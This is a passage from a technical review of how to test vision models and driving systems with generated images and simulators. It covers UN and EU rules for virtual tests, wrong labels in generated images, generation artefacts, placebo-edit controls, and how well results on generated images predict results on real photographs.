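Another approach uses a conventional simulator for the physics and the learned model only to generate the images, as Baresi and colleagues did with their lane-keeping systems. NVIDIA offers the components for this approach. Ren and colleagues write that the maps and boxes for their generator can come from a traffic simulation or from Omniverse, the company's platform for building three-dimensional scenes. NVIDIA (2026) lists "Omniverse with Cosmos" as the simulation part of its vehicle safety system.

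Because the simulator stores every position, the combination reliably records what happened, but it can't establish why. If the learned part draws a pedestrian so faintly that the detector misses them, the simulator will correctly record a collision that the faulty drawing caused. The combination also loses much of the appeal of world models, because someone has to build each unusual object, such as an elephant, and decide how it moves before a car can encounter it. Ren and colleagues call building scenes this way costly and hard to scale. For ordinary traffic the combination looks like the safer choice, because engineers can check its physics separately. Purely predictive models are better suited to finding unusual situations that a tester then rebuilds in a simulator or on a test track.

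### What the rules require of a virtual test

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Regulators expect the evidence to include simulation, track tests and road tests, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026).

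Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* says that the regulation takes effect in January 2027 and that assessors will look at the combined coverage of all three kinds of test. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing coverage. But it also quotes the requirement that manufacturers explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their coverage. Under that requirement, 100,000 virtual kilometres a day are of little use unless the manufacturer can show which situations they contained.

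UN News (2026) reports that virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", but there is apparently no minimum score for realism. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London examines the draft of a parallel UN regulation, which requires manufacturers to document a simulator's assumptions, limits and numerical errors and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The fidelity it requires depends on the risk. London, who works for a company that makes physics-based simulators, thinks there is no threshold because simulation quality is hard to measure. The UN's separate rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, have their own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

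Industry standards also apply, including ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera performing poorly in low sun, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to regulate AI in vehicles mainly through manufacturers' own processes for data, validation and monitoring, in line with ISO 21448 and other standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid separate test procedures for each AI product.

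The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a chapter on the credibility of virtual tests, which the amendments in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left unchanged. The manufacturer must compare the simulation with the real world. Suggested measures include the detection rate, the positions and speeds of vehicles, and the moment when braking begins. The manufacturer sets its own tolerance for differences and must justify it. If the results remain uncertain, it must add a safety margin. The authority reviews a "simulation handbook" and may run its own physical tests.

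This does not rule out generated video, but several requirements are harder to meet with a world model than with a conventional simulator. Tests that use a model with random elements must be exactly repeatable, so the manufacturer has to save every random draw and the generator's version. The manufacturer must also explore the input settings widely enough to find combinations that produce unrealistic behaviour. This is laborious but possible for a simulator with adjustable settings such as fog density, whereas a text prompt has no list of settings to work through.

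The regulation also lets manufacturers validate a simulator part by part, checking the sensors, the surroundings, and the car's steering and brakes separately. A learned renderer attached to a physics engine fits this scheme, because engineers can compare the simulated brakes with real ones without involving the renderer. A world model merges these parts, so manufacturers can only validate it as a whole. They must compare its output with real drives, in scenarios that give good reason to expect the same accuracy in other scenarios. A manufacturer can record a drive on a rainy motorway and generate the same drive, but it has no recording of a robotaxi meeting a tornado. This makes world models hardest to validate for rare events, which are the main reason to use them.

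## What happens when the image no longer matches its label?

A generated image comes only with the label the tester intended, whereas a conventional simulator stores the position of every car, so the tester can look up the correct answer. If the intended label is wrong for even a few percent of the generated images, those images can make up most of the failures that a test reports.

### How labels go wrong

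Sometimes the generator misreads the prompt, as when it drew the band Turnstile instead of a turnstile. It can also follow only part of a prompt. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well image generators follow prompts, gives the example of a prompt for three green candles and six red kangaroos, with the kangaroos to the right of a green koala. The image contains kangaroos, but in the wrong number, colour and place. The label is still correct for a classifier that only has to recognise a kangaroo. But if the classifier fails, a tester who trusts the prompt will blame the colour red, which isn't in the picture.

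An edit can remove the object that defines the class even when the generator follows the prompt correctly. For example, LANCE changed a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labeled "space bar". A new random seed may help when the generator fails to follow the prompt, but here the requested edit itself removes the space bar, so the tester has to choose a different edit.

Searches can drift out of the expected class, because that is an easy way to lower the classifier's score for it. Some classes tolerate more change than others, as the pizzas and teddy bears showed. Riccio and Tonella found an extreme case in 2022 when they tested Sinvad, an older tool that alters latent vectors, on making images of the house number 5 that a classifier would misread. People agreed about 74 of the images and recognised a digit in 67 of them, but only 9% of those 67 still showed a 5. Across five tools,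 an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. One of the five, DLFuzz, makes only slight pixel changes, yet half of its valid images lost their label. Slight changes rarely turn one digit into another, so some of these tiny photographs were probably hard to read from the start.

An image can also show several classes at once, such as a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper, in which case the label is incomplete rather than wrong. In driving tests, the label can be wrong even when every object is right, because a new bend or a slippery surface requires a different action.

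### Boxes, masks and crowds

A detector's label includes a box around each object, and a segmentation model's label is a mask that assigns every pixel to a class. Both can be wrong even when the image shows the right kinds of object. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes that generators make with groups of objects into three families: the total is wrong, the total is right but divided wrongly between classes, or objects merge or run off the edge so that they can't be counted. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture shows five cats, two of the five boxes have the wrong class, but a check of the total won't catch the error.

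Position matters as well. Detection tests compare boxes by intersection over union, the same measure of overlap that segmentation tests use for masks. If the generator moves an object of width $w$ sideways by a distance $d$ (less than $w$) and the old box stays where it was, even a perfect detection scores only

$$\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

If a car 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels, the intersection over union between its new position and its old label is 0.82, which passes the usual limit of 0.5. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide who moves by the same amount scores 0.33, so the test counts two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. The same happens to masks of thin objects such as poles.

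Bounding boxes may no longer fit an image even when its layout is preserved. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draw 12 to 30 objects, then changed the prompt and kept the starting noise. Writing the number in digits instead of words mostly preserved the broad composition but changed the number of objects by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Changing "sunny" to "foggy" in the description of a busy street may therefore produce a similar-looking street with a different number of people.

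### How selection concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images and 300 of them (3%) have the wrong label. The classifier errs on 5% of the other 9,700, or 485 images. The test also counts 95% of the 300 mislabeled images as errors, or 285, because the classifier seldom gives the label the tester expected. A stricter tester keeps only the images that several models all get wrong. Real weaknesses differ from model to model, so perhaps 1% of the correctly labeled images pass this filter, or 97. A wrong label is wrong for every model, so 90% of the mislabeled images pass, or 270.

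| | Images with the right label | Images with the wrong label | Share with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 9,700 | 300 | 3% |
| One classifier errs | 485 | 285 | 37% (285 of 770) |
| Several models all err | 97 | 270 | 74% (270 of 367) |

In general, let $m$ be the share of all images that have the wrong label, $a$ the share of those that the selection keeps, and $b$ the share of good images that it keeps. The share of false failures is

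$$F=\frac{ma}{ma+(1-m)b},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{F}{1-F}=\frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

The second form shows that selection multiplies the odds that an image has the wrong label by $a/b$, which is 19 for the single classifier and 90 for the group. Stricter selection therefore requires more label checking. To keep false failures below 10% without checking, the tester with one classifier could tolerate about 58 wrong labels in 10,000 images, and the tester with several models only about 12.

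A better classifier, like a harder selection, increases the share of reported failures that are false. If the classifier erred on only 1% of the good images, 285 of its 382 reported failures (75%) would be false. LANCE's respondents found the original label implausible in 5% of the edited images. At that rate, a classifier that erred on 20% of the good images would have so many real failures that only a fifth of the total would be false.

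Checking after the selection takes less work, because people look at only 367 images instead of 10,000, but the checking has to be accurate. If the checkers catch 90% of the bad images and discard none of the good ones, 27 bad images remain beside 97 good ones, so 22% of the remaining images are still bad. The people who filtered ImageNet-D after its four-model selection faced this kind of task.

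### How often generators draw what the prompt asks for

$m$ depends on the generator and on how much of the prompt the label uses. For a single everyday object, it has long been small. *GenEval*, the predecessor of *GenEval 2*, uses short prompts for one or two objects, colours, positions and counts up to four. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists automatic GenEval scores. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which made the images for ImageNet-D, drew the right object 98% of the time when the prompt asked for one, both objects 51% of the time when it asked for two, and the right position 7% of the time. Qwen-Image, a 2025 model, scored 99%, 92% and 76% on the same three tasks.

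Kamath and colleagues had people judge the images instead. On the same short prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 42.5% completely right and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 93.1%. Gemini reached 96.7% when a language model first expanded the prompts. The researchers then wrote harder prompts that combine up to ten objects, attributes, counts and relations. The table gives the percentage of each kind of element that people found in the images.

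| Element | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 55.1 | 74.1 | 88.4 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Attributes | 30.4 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Counts | 22.3 | 28.7 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Positions | 11.7 | 16.0 | 37.0 | 60.2 | 70.2 |
| Actions | 17.8 | 28.9 | 44.4 | 71.1 | 86.7 |

The best generator got every element right in only 35.8% of the images. That is accurate enough for testing classifiers, because the label usually depends on one object, but not for testing detectors with labels taken from the prompt.

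Newer generators still don't reliably produce the requested number of objects. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts that asked for two to six objects or parts, such as chairs or the drawers of a dresser. People found the requested number in 92.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-2512, 71.3% of those from Z-Image and 66.6% of those from FLUX.2-dev. Results are much worse for larger groups. When Yue and Vance asked five open models for 12 to 30 objects, the share of images with exactly the right number ranged from 0% to 21%.

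Systems that check and correct their own pictures do better. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) allows up to five rounds of generating or editing per prompt and reaches 84.3 out of 100 on *GenEval 2*'s whole-prompt score, compared with 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. These scores come from learned judges and are not percentages of correct images. People found only 31.0% of the Gemini images completely right. Even the newest commercial generators fail on deliberately extreme prompts. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, gets a strict score of 23.9 on such prompts in *GenOlympiad* (2026).

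Expanding the prompt is the simplest way to get more correct labels. It raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 73.1% to 95.3% on the short prompts. The expanded version of "two backpacks" puts them upright, side by side, on a wooden floor in soft light. This detail makes the label more likely to be correct, but it also makes the image more typical and a weaker test.

### Real test sets have wrong labels too

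Label errors that are just as common in real test sets aren't a good reason to reject generated images. An error rate of 3% to 8% on short prompts is lower than the 11.1% of wrong labels that Guo cites for ImageNet's validation set, but the two figures measure different tasks. ImageNet's classes include many similar dog breeds, while *GenEval*'s objects, such as buses and benches, are easier to tell apart.

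Guo's audit of ImageNet showed that selection affects real photographs in the same way. The fairest comparison uses the same selection rule and the same human checkers for real and generated images.

Label errors in generated images can also occur mainly in one condition or class, which an average hides. In the counting audit by Li and colleagues, annotators could count the chairs in 99.8% of FLUX.2-dev's images but the traffic lights in only 15.6%, because the generator kept putting several signal heads on one pole. A detector tested on these images would seem bad at finding traffic lights even if it found every one.

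### How people should check the labels

The checkers should look at the reported failures, not only at a random sample of all the images, because images with wrong labels are more likely to be reported as failures. In *DILLEMA*, people found far more wrong labels among the failures than in the whole pool. If there are too many failures to check, a random sample of them is enough if it is large. If checkers find no wrong labels among 100 images, the true rate could still be about 3%.

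The question put to people checking the images should not give away the expected label or the classifier's answer. Maryam and colleagues offered a list that contained both, which may have steered the answers. Yue and Vance had people click on every object in a picture without telling them how many the prompt had asked for. They mixed in composite pictures with a known number of objects to see how well people counted. Unaltered photographs would serve a similar purpose in a classification test by showing how often people reject a label even when no generator was involved. The possible answers should include "several of these" and "none of these".

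Annotators also need a separate question for each kind of fault. Kamath and colleagues asked first whether the image matched the prompt and then whether the objects were well formed, so that a dog with two faces could still count as a dog. They also wrote rules for doubtful cases. For example, a partly visible object counts if it is unmistakable, and "left" means the viewer's left. For complex prompts, they replaced the first question with a checklist of every element. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) likewise uses yes-or-no questions for facts, but has people mark visual flaws with a brush. Specialized subjects, such as sharks or X-rays, require expert annotators.

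People will still disagree, and how the tester handles this can change the result. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two people and discarded it if they disagreed about whether it was valid. This removed ten of Sinvad's 20 pizza images. Of the other ten, six were valid, and five of those still showed a pizza. So only five of the 20 images were definitely usable, though the disputed ones could bring the total to as many as 15. The published percentages, 60% valid and 83% of those with the right label, suggest that half were usable because they leave out the disputed images. Reporting the range of five to 15 is more honest than dropping those images, which are often the hard ones the test is meant to find.

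A third annotator can settle many disputes. Kamath and colleagues used three per image and took the majority answer for the short prompts, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the images. Li and colleagues also let annotators call an image ambiguous. In their audit, two people agreed on whether an image was usable in 94.3% of cases. That sounds better than it is, because nearly all the images were usable and two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

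$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it was 0.64. Once both people had accepted an image, they gave the same count 98.4% of the time, so they disagreed mostly about which images to accept. In crowded scenes, the counts also become uncertain. A related measure that Wadhwa and colleagues used for three annotators fell from 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects to 0.33 for requests of 76 to 100. Beyond a certain density, adding annotators won't produce a correct count to test a detector against.

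If the annotators remain split between two classes, a classifier that picks either one hasn't clearly failed. A cautious tester counts a failure on such an image only when the classifier picks a class that no annotator chose.

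## Is the failure caused by the tested model or by flaws in the generated image?

If everyone agrees that a photograph edited with a diffusion model still shows a dog sled, a classifier that labels it as something else is wrong. But the error could be caused by an artefact, which is a trace of the generation process, such as a smeared harness or a pixel pattern that no camera would leave. The error still counts as a failure because people label the image correctly, but it is poor evidence of how the classifier would label a photograph of the same scene.

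### Where artefacts enter

Nearly every image from a latent diffusion model has passed through the decoder of an autoencoder, which leaves artifacts even when nobody edits the image. In *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024), a picture of black and white shapes had 2,975 colours after one pass through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only 52% of its pixels were still pure black or white. The damage is easier to see in small text. The medical image editor in *PRISM* (2025) reproduces many details of the originals but renders their small text poorly. According to *DNA* (2026), an autoencoder pulls an image unlike its training data towards the images it was trained on, so unusual pictures should change the most.

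The damage can also depend on the class. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) describes a test in which chest X-rays went through the same autoencoder and then to a disease classifier. The score was the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates an X-ray with the disease above one without it. It fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions but rose from 0.877 to 0.881 for fluid around the lungs. An average over all diseases would not show most of this difference.

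Inversion adds its own errors. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, measured them as

$$\text{DIRE}(x)=\lvert x-R(I(x))\rvert$$

where $I$ finds the noise behind an image and $R$ regenerates the image from it. Photographs came back less exactly than generated images did, and the difference was consistent enough to train a detector on.

Masks can leave seams in an edited image. To build ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues removed each animal from its photograph, resized it and put it back. Pasting the animal in gave a worse FID (50.64) than using a diffusion model to blend the animal and background (32.59). Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance saturates colours. Guidance from a classifier can also distort shapes.

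Finally, the generator may draw something impossible. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes distorted hands, faces and words to noisy training images from the web and the limited capacity of the networks. Small, complicated regions are most at risk. A face of 60 by 70 pixels is more likely to come out wrong than one of 300 by 350, which is a problem for tests with distant pedestrians.

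### What people notice

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of visible artefacts. Tens of thousands of people judged 450 generated pictures of people and 149 photographs, and correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs. The researchers then marked the artefacts, sometimes several in one picture, in the 218 generated pictures that more than a fifth of viewers had mistaken for photographs.

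| Type of artefact | Examples | Share of the 218 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, garbled text | 58.7% |
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 51.4% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, the look of a film still | 39.0% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions | 9.2% |
| Sociocultural | Uniforms that no army wears | 5.5% |

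The generators date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones make fewer anatomical mistakes. But Kamali and colleagues chose their pictures from more than 3,000 candidates. When they generated 482 more from a sample of the same prompts and kept them all, 84% were easier to recognise as generated than the chosen ones. In an automated test, usually nobody selects the images.

Anyone checking test images also needs enough time to look at each one. Participants recognised 72% of the generated pictures as generated after one second and 82% after 20 seconds, and the extra time helped most with functional flaws. Realism ratings need unaltered photographs for comparison, because people mistook about a quarter of the real photographs for generated ones.

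The study didn't include a classifier, so it can't show which of these flaws cause errors. Slack guitar strings probably don't matter to a model that only has to recognise a guitar, but a waxy surface might, because it changes the texture of the whole object. In Baresi and colleagues' driving tests, the least realistic edits accounted for 411 of the 600 failures, but they also changed the scene the most.

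Using a learned artefact detector to discard bad images can remove good ones too. Earlier training sets for such detectors contained so many malformed hands that the detectors learned to flag every hand, including correct ones. A tester who filtered images with one would be left with very few images of people. *DiffDoctor* reduced the problem by adding real photographs and many well-drawn examples to the training data.

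### Traces that people can't see

An image can look perfect and still reveal which program made it. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, uses the fact that an image which has already come out of an autoencoder hardly changes when it goes through again, whereas a photograph changes more. If $R(v)$ is the copy of image $v$ after one such trip, and $\phi_\ell$ is the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ of a large vision network computes from an image, the score is

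$$s_\ell(v)=-\log\big(1-\cos(\phi_\ell(v),\phi_\ell(R(v)))\big)$$

A high score means the network measures little difference between the image and its copy, so the image is probably generated. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, the method caught 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. But it needed exactly the right decoder. With near-identical versions of the same decoders, it caught only 7% to 42%, so even a minor update to a generator can change the trace.

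The trace was much stronger in the network's middle layers than in its last layer. A vision network can therefore pick up a trace without its final answer depending on it, so detecting that an image is generated doesn't prove that the artefact causes errors.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied when such traces do matter. They took 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers to predict from those numbers how each image had been processed. With CLIP-type networks, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time about which of six JPEG compression settings had been used, although the differences are often invisible. Some information about the camera could be recovered even with 95% of the picture covered.

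They then labelled each test image by finding the most similar training images. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the training images had a different JPEG setting from the test image. It fell much further when the wrong classes shared the test image's setting and the correct class didn't. When only the correct class shared it, the JPEG trace helped. By analogy, a generator's trace should do most harm when it resembles something typical of a wrong class. CLIP-type networks were the most sensitive, which fits CLIP's drop in accuracy from reconstruction alone on ImageNet-E, but not its much smaller drop in LANCE's control.

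Using detail that people ignore helps classifiers label images correctly. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, using either the whole image, only its fine detail or only its coarse shapes. They then repeated the training on copies that had been through an autoencoder. The table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy on unaltered photographs.

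| Part of the image used | No autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | SDXL autoencoder | Flux autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 73.0 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| Fine detail only | 51.6 | 37.6 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Coarse shapes only | 64.5 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 63.4 |

Classifiers identified more than half of the photographs from fine detail alone, compared with one in 200 by guessing. The autoencoders damaged this detail, lowering accuracy by about 14 points, while accuracy based on coarse shapes fell by less than two. These classifiers were trained on copies and then tested on photographs, which is the reverse of testing a classifier with generated images, so the losses may differ in size in such a test.

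### When generated images are easier than photographs

Artefacts can make a classifier look worse than it is, but a generator can also make it look better. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompt was only a class name, classifiers trained on photographs were increasingly accurate on images from newer generators. Classifiers trained on images from newer generators, however, were increasingly inaccurate on photographs. The researchers conclude that newer generators produce clear, attractive examples but leave out much of the variety of real photographs. This may partly explain why CLIP scored about 20 points higher on the images generated for ImageNet-D than on ImageNet.

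The two biases can cancel out. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of photographs right, 92% of generated images without snow, and 80% of images from the same generator with snow. Snow lowers its accuracy by 12 points, but comparing the snow images with photographs would show no loss, because the generator's clean, centred objects are easier to classify. A test that starts from prompts therefore needs generated images without the condition as its baseline, not photographs. More detailed prompts also help. Captions written from real photographs made the generated images more varied but hardly improved their textures.

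### Five versions of each photograph

A tester can separate the causes by comparing five versions of a photograph: the original, a reconstruction with no edit, a placebo edit that shouldn't matter, the edit of interest, and the same edit made by a second generator. The placebo should cover the same area as the real edit and use the same settings. For example, to test whether snow confuses a classifier, the tester could replace the grass behind each animal with snow for the real edit and with different grass for the placebo. The second generator needs its own placebo.

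If $A$ is the accuracy on each version, the effect of snow is

$$\Delta=(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{snow}})-(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{grass}})$$

The first bracket is the drop in accuracy after the edit of interest, and the second is the drop after the placebo. Because all the versions come from the same photographs, the original's accuracy cancels and $\Delta$ is $A_{\text{grass}}-A_{\text{snow}}$. The original is still useful, since comparing it with the placebo shows how much the editing itself lowers accuracy.

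Here are invented results, in per cent, for two classifiers on 1,000 photographs:

| Version | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 80 |
| Reconstruction | 80 | 79 |
| Different grass | 75 | 78 |
| Snow | 63 | 67 |
| Different grass, second generator | 79 | 78 |
| Snow, second generator | 68 | 67 |

Most of the difference between A's and B's losses in snow comes from the first generator. Compared with the originals, A loses 19 points in that generator's snow images and B loses 13. Subtracting the reconstruction loss still leaves 17 and 12. But when the same generator changes the grass to other grass, A loses seven points and B loses two. Subtracting these losses from the original 19 and 13 leaves a snow effect of 12 points for A and 11 for B. With the second generator, the effect is 11 points for both.

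The remaining one-point gap means nothing with this many photographs. Suppose that A gets 160 photographs wrong in snow that it got right with different grass, and 40 the other way round. The net loss is 120 photographs, or 12 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{160+40-120^2/1000}}{1000}\approx 1.4\text{ points}$$

The gap between two such effects has a standard error of about two points.

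### What a reconstruction leaves out

Many studies use reconstruction as their only control. *DDxBasis* (2026), which uses edited images to explain medical classifiers, shows why that isn't enough. Its editor guides the image towards a new description and away from the old one. When the two descriptions are the same, the guidance term vanishes and the program returns the plain reconstruction. The reconstruction control therefore tests the inversion and the regeneration, but not the drawing of new content, such as snow around an animal's legs or the background behind a removed object. LANCE's reconstruction control has the same gap. As its control, *DDxBasis* uses a random edit of the same size.

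A reconstruction is still much better than no control. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports a control experiment on 500 photographs. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 9.4% of cases after the editor removed an object and in 3.6% after an edit that was meant to change nothing. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Without the control, reasoning first would appear to make the model about 1.5 times as sensitive to missing objects. Subtracting the control rate gives an effect of 5.8 percentage points both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

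ImageNet-E contains something closer to a placebo, although Li and colleagues didn't present it as one. They used guidance of equal strength in opposite directions to make backgrounds simpler or more complex. The table shows how many points accuracy fell for each version.

| Model under test | Reconstruction | Simpler background | More complex background | Complex minus simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
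| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 6.05 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 4.75 | 13.62 | 8.87 |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 3.11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 1.11 |
| CLIP | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 3.72 |

Every model lost several more points on images with simpler backgrounds than on images that were only reconstructed, even though a simpler background should make an animal easier to recognise. Some of that loss may be real, because a plain background removes helpful context, such as the water around a fish. The rest probably comes from the editing. Complex backgrounds lower CLIP's score by 10.4 points and ResNet-50's by a similar 11.4 when the baseline is reconstruction, but by 3.7 and 6.1 when the baseline is the simpler background. The second baseline is imperfect, since guidance towards complexity may leave more visible noise than guidance towards simplicity.

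Adversarial training, which makes a classifier more resistant to tiny pixel changes, cut ResNet-50's reconstruction loss by two-thirds (second row) but did not reduce its loss on complex backgrounds. This suggests that faint traces explain much of the reconstruction loss but little of the background loss.

For models that answer questions, a tester can keep the image and change the question. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erase an object from a scene that suggests it, such as a remote control from a living room, and ask whether it is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited image. They measure reliance on the scene as the error rate on the first question minus the error rate on the second. Any flaw that makes the model generally worse affects both error rates and cancels out in the subtraction. A smudge where the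 remote control used to be might affect only the first, so they also made placebo edits. On two models, these changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. With an object detector, a tester can run a similar control by checking whether it still finds the objects that the edit didn't touch.

### Choosing a second generator, and the limits of subtraction

A second generator is useful only if its flaws differ from the first's. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark that rightly gave four editors identical prompts for each photograph. But one of the four, FireRed-Image-Edit, builds on Qwen-Image, and another is Qwen's own editor, so similar results from those two would be weaker evidence. Even unrelated generators can share a weakness. The three autoencoders that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tried damaged fine detail almost equally.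 If snow lowers a classifier's score by 14 points with both generators, some of the loss may still come from a flaw they share, and only the placebo can reveal this.

The tester must also save all the versions at the same size, in the same file format and at the same quality. This is easy to get wrong. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a collection for training detectors of generated images, every photograph is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A program could separate the two by width, without looking at what they show.

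Processing the images is another check. In Pandey's tests, resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, made trained detectors miss 19 to 27 more generated images in every hundred. If the same processing removes most of a classifier's failures without changing its accuracy on the originals, those failures probably depended on a fine pattern. Failures that remain could still come from a larger flaw, such as a merged strap.

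Subtracting the placebo's accuracy drop from that of the edit of interest assumes that the generator's flaws reduce accuracy equally in both. The flaws may reduce it more when the edit adds snow, either because snow is harder to generate or because snow has already made the classifier unsure, so a slight flaw is enough to cause an error. In the second case, snow and the flaw cause the error together, and no control can determine how much each contributed. Because the result is an average over many photographs, it can show that snow affects a classifier, but not whether snow or a bad edit caused the error on a particular image.

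## Do results on generated images predict results on real ones?

If a classifier does worse on generated snow than on a placebo edit, the generated snow probably causes the extra errors. Real snow may look different, and only photographs can show whether it causes the same errors. The photographs a tester needs depend on what the test on generated images is meant to predict.

### Scores, rankings and weaknesses

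A test on generated images can predict the score a model would get on real images, how several models would rank, or the conditions in which one model fails. It may predict one of these without predicting the others. Suppose three classifiers score 80%, 75% and 70% on photographs of snow, and 60%, 55% and 50% on generated snow. The generated images rank the classifiers correctly, but every score is 20 points too low.

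To check the scores, the tester runs the same models on generated images and on photographs of the same things. If $g_i$ and $r_i$ are the two scores of model $i$, the mean absolute error over $n$ models is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert g_i-r_i\rvert$$

A rank correlation suits the second claim. Spearman's $\rho$ uses $d_i$, the difference between a model's places in the two rankings:

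$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. In the example with three classifiers, both correlations are 1, although the mean absolute error is 20 points.

The tester can check a weakness by comparing error rates on photographs with and without the suspected cause, such as flies on flowers and flies elsewhere. Weather tests need a similar comparison because the generated and real fog images usually show different streets. ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, also has fair-weather photographs of the same places. The tester can therefore compare how much the score drops from fair weather to fog in the generated and real sets, instead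 of comparing the raw scores.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, show how much the choice of statistic matters. They ran 24 face-recognition models on 12 collections of generated faces and seven of real ones. Each model's score on a collection is its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs of faces equally often. The table gives the average correlation between scores on each generated collection and scores on the real ones.

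| Generated collection | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Vec2Face | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CemiFace | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.31 | −0.38 |

SynMulti-PIE ranks the models no better than chance, although its Pearson correlation makes it look usable. This can happen when a few models do far worse than the others on both sets, because those few largely determine the correlation and the order of the remaining models hardly affects it.

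Real collections don't agree perfectly either, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the disagreement among them as a baseline. The generated collections MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with the real ones about as well as the real ones agreed with each other. Their accuracy results differed from the real ones by about three percentage points. But at the strictest setting, which allows no false matches, the share of genuine pairs rejected differed by an average of 24 points. These images can therefore replace photographs for measuring accuracy, but not for measuring how often genuine pairs are rejected at that setting.

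### The same questions with two generators

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on their knowledge of everyday life in 16 regions. The model must choose which of four regions a pictured item, such as a dish or a sport, belongs to. The benchmark uses 4,916 pictures made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. To test whether these could replace photographs, Tan and colleagues picked 100 facts at random and prepared three pictures for each: one that people had found on the web, one from the older Gemini 2.0 and one from Gemini 2.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

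| Model under test | Chosen by people | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83 | 63 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78 | 55 | 76 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68 | 47 | 67 |
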